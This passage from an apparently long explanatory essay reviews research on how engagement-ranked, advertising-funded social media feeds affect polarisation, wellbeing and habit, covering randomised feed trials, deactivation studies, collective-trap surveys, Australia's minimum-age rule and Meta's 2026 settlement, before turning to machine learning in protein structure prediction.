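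This argument also challenges an assumption that Acemoglu's model shares with Hopenhayn and Squintani's, that the total number of researchers is fixed. Under that assumption, anyone who works on adverts is unavailable for other work. In practice, high salaries at Google and Facebook probably persuaded more students to learn machine learning, and orders from these companies helped to pay for better chips. Some of those people and most of those chips were later useful outside advertising. If advertising increased the supply of researchers and chips enough, medicine could have ended up with more machine learning than it would have had otherwise.

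That argument is more convincing over twenty years than over one. Training an experienced engineer takes years, so a company that hires a hundred more this year mostly takes them from other employers. The supply of advanced chips is also limited in the short run. The long-run benefit of a larger supply may outweigh the short-run harm, but nobody has measured either well enough to compare them.

An extra dollar of advertising profit also may not go to science. Suppose a company spends two cents of each extra dollar on open research, and each dollar of that research is worth $10 to society. The extra dollar of profit then produces 20 cents of public benefit through research, while a dollar spent directly on the same research produces $10. These figures are invented, but the gap would remain large unless companies spent a far greater share of their profits on open research.

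Direct research funding still has to come from someone. Advertising profits financed AlphaFold without a parliamentary vote or an appeal to donors, and a company that lost those profits might have cut the laboratory. This history is therefore good evidence that abruptly shrinking the advertising business could set back some scientific research. It is much weaker evidence that another engineer should work on adverts when a hospital or research institute could pay the same person to work on its own problems.

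## What engagement ranking does to content and politics

Critics often blame engagement ranking for making politics angrier. If they are right, advertising-funded feeds also harm people who never use them, which adds to the external harm in Acemoglu's formula. Several research teams have tested the claim by changing the order of posts in people's feeds. Ranking clearly affects what people see, but its effects on what they believe are smaller and vary between trials.

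### Why a ranker might promote posts people don't want

A ranking system learns from clicks, replies and viewing time, which people often give without much thought. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less between people. A system that maximises predicted engagement will therefore favour posts that provoke such reactions, even if nobody at the company intends this.

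In the simple formula given earlier, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5. A clear explanation of a new tax might have an 8% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.13. A post calling the tax's supporters traitors might have a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.27. The insult appears first, even if the reader would prefer the explanation and replies only to object.

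Posts near the top also get more reactions, and those reactions train the next version of the model. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs became far more popular than the rest, and the same song's popularity varied widely between groups that had started out identical. A song's quality, measured in a control group, predicted its success poorly.

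Lerman attributes both political polarisation and worsening adolescent mental health to this process. The paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements, so it can't show how much ranking contributes to either problem. People may also see angry posts simply because they choose to follow angry accounts. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through their own subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had earlier blamed its recommendations.

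### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the algorithm's influence from users' own choices. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American Twitter users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets of posts, mixed together in random order.

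The posts the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's choices, by 0.17 SD. They felt a little happier as well as angrier, so the algorithm seems to have favoured emotional posts in general.

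The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see more posts like each one. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to the recent ones, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The theory about impulses therefore fits political posts quite well, but the rest of the feed gives it little support.

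The audit measured reactions immediately after people read each post, and participants had to rate posts they might normally have scrolled past. It may also understate the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them.

### Do toxic posts keep people on a site?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, used a browser extension to hide posts that software had flagged as toxic on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Average time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and people moved some of their time to sites where the extension hid nothing. In another trial, which hid adverts, time on Facebook rose slightly, if at all. People therefore behaved as if toxic posts, unlike adverts, attracted them.

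In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev varied the toxicity of posts and measured how people engaged with them and how much money they wanted for transcribing a hundred of them. The combined results suggest that toxicity can raise engagement while making users worse off, though the evidence on welfare is mixed. There is stronger evidence that people spend less time on a platform when they see fewer toxic posts. This gives the platform a reason to tolerate such posts, particularly if some of its users would otherwise go to a competitor.

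### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known trials took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Facebook and Instagram users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the usual ranking.

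People spent less time on the chronological feed. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Removing the ranking therefore cut their time by about a fifth. It also changed what they saw:

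| Kind of post | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Facebook's ranking thus seems to have promoted rude posts, as Twitter's promoted angry ones, but to have held back posts from unreliable sources. A chronological feed would probably show fewer rude posts but more posts from unreliable sources.

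Despite these changes, the trial found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties), people's views about political issues, or their political knowledge.

Two companion trials on Facebook had similar results. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants ended up knowing less about the news but were no less polarised. The other showed participants about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that this had no measurable effect on any of the eight political attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

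Neil Malhotra, who worked on the chronological trial, offered two explanations in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*: that political attitudes are "very sticky", and that people who find a feed dull may turn to cable television or internet forums that are just as polarising.

Meta could reject a proposed study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

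### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that these changes altered the control group's feed during the trial by Guess and colleagues, who had not reported them.

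Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial. This drop could account for much of the difference between the feeds in the trial, where the chronological feed contained about 69% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the trial, the difference in normal times would have been only about 28% (1.69 × 0.76 = 1.28).

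The true figure is probably between 28% and 69%, because the drop began in early November and the trial had started in late September. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

The criticism applies most directly to what people saw. It could also matter for attitudes, since a chronological feed might have compared more favourably with Facebook's ordinary ranking than with its emergency one. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Meta has not disclosed when it made most of the 63 changes or exactly what they did.

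### Moving hostile political posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of post. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Before the experiment changed the feeds, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

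The trial took place in the summer of 2024 and included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down one group's feeds and added them to another group's feeds for a week. Each group had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The effects were similar in size even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the second saw only 23% more. This may be a coincidence, given the wide margins of error, or people may react more strongly to extra posts that take their own side, which is the kind the extension added.

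Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, by about five points out of 100 for anger and four for sadness. These differences had disappeared by the survey after the trial. The researchers found no significant change in time on X, reposts or likes, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of engagement.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

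In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to keep to either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The main analysis covers the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the trial could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

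Switching the algorithm on for people who had used the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who did not. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions, and neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people supported.

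The algorithm showed people more political posts, particularly conservative ones. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common than in the chronological feed, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts if they had switched back to the chronological feed.

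Switching an algorithm off may do so little because the algorithm has already helped people choose whom to follow. If so, the chronological trial on Facebook and Instagram measured only the part of the ranking's influence that disappears within three months, and it doesn't rule out that the ranking had affected people's politics.

Differences between users may also explain why only switching the algorithm on had effects. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and found the same pattern, but they could not adjust for personality. People who like to control what they see may react differently when an algorithm chooses for them.

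### Ranking for something other than engagement

One alternative is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated and selecting the ten the person most wanted to see. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but they became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own party became rarer, while attacks on the other party remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, they greatly reduced hostility without giving people more posts from their own side.

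The largest test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which invited researchers to submit algorithms and tried the best ones on real feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Over about six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension gave each participant either the platform's usual ranking or one of five alternatives, three from the competition and two that the organisers chose. Some of the alternatives promoted "bridging" posts, meaning ones that might improve relations between opposing groups.

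| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
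| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Together, the five algorithms reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would move a person of average polarisation down to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

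Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison is correct, but it sounds impressive mainly because polarisation rises by only about 0.6 degrees a year.

The result could be a fluke. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if the algorithms had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 40%, assuming the outcomes were independent. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although dropouts did not differ noticeably between the groups. But all five estimates point towards less polarisation, and Piccardi and colleagues already found a change in the same direction, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

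Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the new algorithms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news. Demoting toxic posts while promoting bridging ones looks like the most promising of the five algorithms, since it reduced polarisation without a significant effect on users' experience.

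The alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants in the advert-hiding trial spent about 11 minutes a day on Facebook, so if these users were similar, their time there fell by about 3%. That is much less than the 10% drop from hiding toxic posts or the drop of about a fifth from a chronological feed. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximise time on the site, so some improvements might not reduce engagement.

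The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment with rankings that aim at agreement or accuracy. A bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another algorithm made people's factual judgements more accurate than engagement-based or random ranking did.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials changed feeds in different ways. Moving hostile posts down makes people see less of what plausibly makes them dislike their opponents. A chronological feed on Facebook removed rude posts but added political and unreliable ones, and the effects of these two changes on attitudes may have cancelled out. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives the choice of algorithms as the most likely reason its results differ from those of the 2020 trials.

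X is also more political than Facebook or Instagram. Politics made up about half of the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected from X, compared with 13.5% of Facebook feeds and 5.3% of Instagram feeds in 2020. A change in ranking affects less political material when most of the feed is about family and hobbies. The timing may matter too, because few Americans were likely to change their political views in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign.

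The trials' lengths explain less of the difference in their results than one might expect. Piccardi and colleagues found a change in how people felt about their political opponents after a week, while the 2020 trials found none after three months. Nobody has shown that this change lasts after the feed returns to normal.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but not in affective polarisation, which may be harder to shift. Their margin of error on polarisation was also wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, so the two results are compatible.

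All of these trials could have missed much larger effects because each changed the feeds of only a few thousand people while everyone else kept the usual ranking. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the algorithm, and politicians and journalists still wrote for the main audience. If an entire platform stopped rewarding outrage, authors might produce less of it.

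Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more, especially since their extension could not alter feeds on phones. This is plausible, but people who post adapt to any ranking, sometimes in ways its designers don't want. A chronological feed, for instance, gives people a reason to post constantly. Members of the team are now building feeds for the social network Bluesky, which could eventually provide evidence from a service that uses such rankings all the time.

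### What the trials can't say about advertising

None of these trials tested whether advertising causes platforms to rank posts the way they do. Facebook, Instagram, X and Reddit sold adverts throughout, whichever ranking a participant had, and Milli and colleagues left adverts out of their data. The closest experiment removed political adverts from Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election to test their effect on voters. According to Stray and colleagues, it found no effect on political attitudes. The platforms' business stayed the same during that experiment.

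Advertising could make ranking worse or better. If toxic posts keep people on Facebook longer, the company can show more adverts. But many advertisers don't want to appear beside such posts, so X's software checks the neighbouring posts before it places an advert. A subscription service would have no advertisers to object to angry posts, and it might also promote them if they persuaded people to renew.

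Advertising also does not obviously explain why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that a feed's effects depend partly on the preferences of the platform's owner. But they cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the company.

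## What platform use does to wellbeing

The ranking trials changed what people saw on a platform but kept them on it. Economists have studied the effects of the platforms themselves by paying users to leave and by comparing colleges that got Facebook at different times. These studies mostly find small harms to wellbeing. They measure the effect of a whole product, so the harm could come from any part of it.

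### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri et al., 2020) studied Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections. The researchers asked participants how much money they would want for leaving Facebook for four weeks, and about 1,600 would do it for less than $102. The researchers paid a random group of these people $102 to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the rest.

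Leaving Facebook freed an hour a day for the average person, as Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) reported in the first version of their paper. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile if wellbeing follows a bell curve. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations. Their views on policy became less polarised, but their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

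The participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better, which could have influenced their answers. Their later behaviour suggests the benefit was at least partly real. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using the Facebook app 23% less than the comparison group.

For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to run a study about 20 times as large before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The study therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

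People who left Facebook reported an improvement of 0.060 SD in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move the median person to the 52.4th percentile. For Instagram the improvement was 0.041 SD, or the 51.6th percentile. Averaged over both apps and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The average psychological intervention, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, has an effect of 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook was about 22% as effective and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result is less certain because it is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they tested.

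People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the freed time on other apps. Those who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only nine minutes. Leaving Instagram did not significantly reduce total app time. The study therefore mostly compares using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. If all these apps affect mood in similar ways, giving them all up could help more than these results suggest.

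Seven earlier experiments found an average effect of 0.11 SD, almost twice the Facebook result. The largest estimate, 0.47 SD, came from a study of only 140 people. Small studies often give extreme results by chance, so the 2020 estimates are probably more reliable. However, fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the 2020 study. People who depend heavily on Facebook, whether it helps or harms them, may have been especially unwilling to leave for $25 a week.

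The election could also have made the platforms more upsetting than usual. But people who were more active in politics did not gain significantly more from leaving, so there is no clear sign that political posts explain the effect. The study was part of the same project with Meta as the 2020 ranking trials, and several of its authors worked for the company.

### When Facebook reached the colleges

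Facebook's early expansion changed whole communities at once, whereas when one person leaves, their friends are still on it. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a national survey of student health.

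Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time across colleges. Suppose the share of students with poor mental health rises by three percentage points at a college after Facebook arrives, and by one point over the same period at a college that does not have it yet. The researchers would attribute the extra two points to Facebook. This is correct only if the share would have changed by the same amount at both colleges without Facebook. That assumption could fail because selective colleges tended to get Facebook first, but the researchers also used methods that allow for some differences in trend.

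Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25% to 27% of students. The effect on the average student was about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job.

The most likely explanation is that students compared their own lives unfavourably with others'. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers found no significant evidence that the internet harmed students by disrupting their lives in other ways.

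Facebook had no news feed during this expansion, so engagement ranking can't explain the harm. Being able to look up what other people were doing seems to have been enough to cause it. Ranking could still make the harm worse, for instance by showing people more of the parties they missed, but switching to chronological feeds would not necessarily remove this kind of harm.

### Habit and self-control

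One explanation for why people keep using these platforms, even if they feel slightly better without them, is that they use them more than they intend to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, measuring their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes less a day than the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps now therefore makes people want to use them more later, which economists call a habit.

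A second treatment let people set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so in most cases people could not lift it on impulse. Nobody paid them to set limits, but their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for a tool that only restricts their own choices.

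The researchers then combined the two results in a mathematical model and concluded that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the effect of the limits because use is habit-forming, so an extra half hour today makes an extra half hour tomorrow more likely. The number depends on assumptions, such as how quickly a habit fades.

Participants also varied widely around the average. In a 2026 policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate the resulting loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what people gain from social media are much higher, from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year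 for a single platform, so people can overuse social media and still benefit from it.

The paid group used the apps less, and their wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

The experiment changed how much people used the apps, not how the apps were designed, so it can't show whether ranking, endless scrolling or simply the presence of friends leads people to overuse them. It also took place before short videos filled so much of the feed, so the problem may have grown since. A company that sells adverts earns money from all 48 of those minutes, so it has little reason to offer limits that are hard to override.

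### The collective trap

People might use something they would be better off without for reasons other than poor self-control. Some students, for example, may use Instagram only because all their friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid, or would be willing to pay, for three ways of leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

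| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only I leave | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| I leave, and the researchers have also offered other participants money to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at my university leave, including me | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok or Instagram user would have to be paid to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit together. The study's term for this is a "product market trap", in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. Of TikTok users, 60% were willing to pay for everyone to quit the platform, as were 46% of Instagram users.

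The usual way of measuring what a product is worth can miss this. It calculates:

individual value = value of using it − value of being without it while others use it

But the value of the product's existence is:

value of existence = value of using it − value of a world where nobody has it

Economists usually assume that people without a product are equally well off whether or not others use it. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, their current situation, using TikTok, is worth −$24. They want $55 to quit while others stay, so being the one person without it must be worth −$79. The individual value of TikTok is therefore −24 − (−79) = $55. This looks like a large benefit, but all of it comes from escaping a harm that TikTok's popularity creates.

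The surveys of free services described earlier asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up a service while everyone else kept it. Their figures for Facebook, about $31 to $48 a month, could far overstate what society gains from it, because part of the money may be compensation for being left out. This problem affects the figures for search engines and online maps much less, because few people would feel left out without them. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated their experiment with map apps, students still placed a large positive value on the apps even if everyone would lose access. The nine-year study of Facebook adverts is also less affected, because it compares two groups who would both be left out in the same way.

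Time away from a platform can also lower the payment people want for staying off it. In the 2018 experiment, four weeks away from Facebook reduced the amount people wanted for another four weeks away by 13%. In the first version of the paper, Allcott and colleagues described this kind of bias as probably minor compared with the benefits of Facebook, but in the published version they emphasised that the usual measures may overstate those benefits.

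One objection to the trap experiment is that students may not have believed a collective exit would happen, since the researchers would organise one only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In an earlier draft of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) report that students put the chance of a collective exit from Instagram at about 45%. Students who thought an exit more likely placed an even lower value on Instagram's existence, so disbelief probably did not cause the result.

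Students may also have wanted to close TikTok because they disapprove of the company, or of people staring at their phones, rather than because they fear being left out. The researchers used map apps partly to check for this, but the check is limited because hardly anyone disapproves of maps. However, among users who wished the platform they used did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

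When asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, but the offers of money had shown a higher share for TikTok. This inconsistency makes the share of people in a trap quite uncertain, even if the trap itself is real. The participants were also all college students who had agreed to a study about deactivating their accounts, and a month offline with classmates may appeal more than losing an app for good.

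Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that helps groups spend time away from social media, so they have a financial interest in the idea. They disclose this in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). They also point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. For example, TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts.

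A trap can arise without advertising. Apple earns its money mainly from selling devices, and iPhones show messages from other phones in green bubbles, which some teenagers dread. A ranking system could deepen a trap by promoting the posts people most fear missing, but the experiment did not test this.

### The dispute over adolescents

Public concern is mostly about teenagers, but none of the studies so far included anyone under 18, apart perhaps from a few young college students. The studies are relevant to teenagers only if teenagers react in similar ways to adults.

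Young Americans' mental health has worsened. The number of 18- to 23-year-olds reporting a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge blame social media for much of the decline, especially among girls, and point out that it began as social media and smartphones spread. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that the evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For instance, teenagers who are already unhappy may turn to social media.

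Surveys that compare heavy and light users can't easily settle whether platform use harms wellbeing. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to data from their 2020 study, the results differed unpredictably from the experiment's and sometimes had the wrong sign. The strength of a correlation between social media use and depression may therefore be a poor guide to whether social media is harmful.

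The experiments somewhat support the view that average effects are small. Psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, and leaving Instagram for five weeks helped this age group by only about 17% of that amount. But a short break from one app can't undo the effects of growing up with many of them, or of having friends who all use them. Braghieri and colleagues studied whole colleges and estimated, under strong assumptions, that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades.

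A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. An average effect of 0.05 SD could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that one person in ten feels worse by 0.5 SD and nobody else is affected. Some evidence supports the second pattern. The harm from Facebook's arrival was greatest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and these students also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression, go to therapy and take antidepressants.

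In the 2020 study, women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, improving by 0.111 standard deviations. This is nearly three times the average effect, but it would move the middle person only to about the 54th percentile. This comparison was unplanned, and the differences between the four age and sex groups fell just short of statistical significance. With Facebook, people over 35 gained more from leaving than younger users did.

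This evidence makes it reasonable to think that Instagram harms some young women, but not that it harms most teenagers severely. The results for young adults do not rule out larger effects at 13 or 14. They also do not show whether a teenager with few friends nearby gains more from online company than others lose.

### Australia's minimum age

Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having social media accounts. Because the rule applies to a whole age group at once, it could provide evidence that paying individuals to leave can't. If a collective trap is the main problem, children should gain more from leaving together than from leaving alone, since they would miss less.

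The number of accounts that platforms close measures compliance, not wellbeing. Some children will open accounts under a false age, and others can still watch whatever a platform shows to people without an account. If half the class stays on Instagram, the children who obey the rule could feel more left out than before.

The rule's effect on wellbeing is harder to evaluate because the government did not assign the rule at random. Researchers can compare Australian children with those in other countries, but countries differ in many other ways. They can also compare 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the rule also affects 16-year-olds whose younger friends have lost their accounts. The rule may affect children who never join a platform more than those who had to give up an account at 15, so results from the first year could understate its long-run effect, whether good or bad.

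Because the rule removes whole accounts, even a clear improvement would not show that ranking or advertising had caused the harm. To test that, researchers would have to let some teenagers keep their accounts with a different feed or without adverts.

### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, Meta settled a case in which US states accused it of designing addictive products for children. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay and to change Instagram and Facebook. According to Bomey's *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety* (2026), the central allegation was that the design of both apps harmed children.

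News reports agree that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion but differ on how many states are involved. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, gives 29. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety settlement* (2026) gives 47, plus the District of Columbia and some territories. The smaller figure may be the number of states that were suing Meta in this case, and the larger one the number that will receive money.

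The settlement reduced Meta's third-quarter operating income by about $9.9 billion, which suggests that Meta expects to pay less than the $17.1 billion maximum. Meta earns $9.9 billion from advertising in about two weeks, and $17.1 billion in less than four.

A settlement does not establish that Instagram or Facebook caused harm, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of a much larger penalty. The amount depends on that risk as well as on any damage to children. In March 2026, a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* did find Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. But that verdict concerns what probably happened to one person, so it does not establish how the platforms affect teenagers in general.

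The changes to the apps could be more informative than the payments. Researchers have mostly studied what happens when people give up an entire platform, but a company that changes one feature at a time can measure the effect of each. If Meta introduced the changes for randomly chosen groups of teenagers first and let independent researchers see the results, those researchers could find out which parts of the design affect sleep, mood or time on the app.

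## What machine learning has done for science

Since Hammerbacher's complaint, Google, AI laboratories, universities and weather services have applied machine learning to hard scientific problems. It now predicts the shapes of proteins and forecasts the weather better than older methods on most measures, and in 2026 it helped settle some of the most famous questions in mathematics. It has been slower to produce new drugs and materials.

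Progress has been fastest where scientists already shared a lot of data and could check predictions easily, and slower where they have to confirm each prediction in a laboratory or a clinical trial.

| | What goes in | What comes out | How people check it | Time for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | A protein's chemical sequence | Its three-dimensional shape | Measure the shape in a laboratory | Months or years |
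| Weather | The state of the atmosphere now | Its state in the coming days | Wait and compare | Days |
| Mathematics | A precise question | A proof or counterexample | Run a proof-checking program | Often minutes or hours |
| Drugs | Data on diseases and molecules | A molecule that might help | Laboratory tests, then trials on patients | Often ten years or more |
| Materials | Data on known crystals | New crystals that should be stable | Make the crystal and measure it | Days to months |

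### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. But measuring the shape can take years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. It compares the chain with related ones from many other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close together. AlphaFold gives each part of its prediction a confidence score out of 100.

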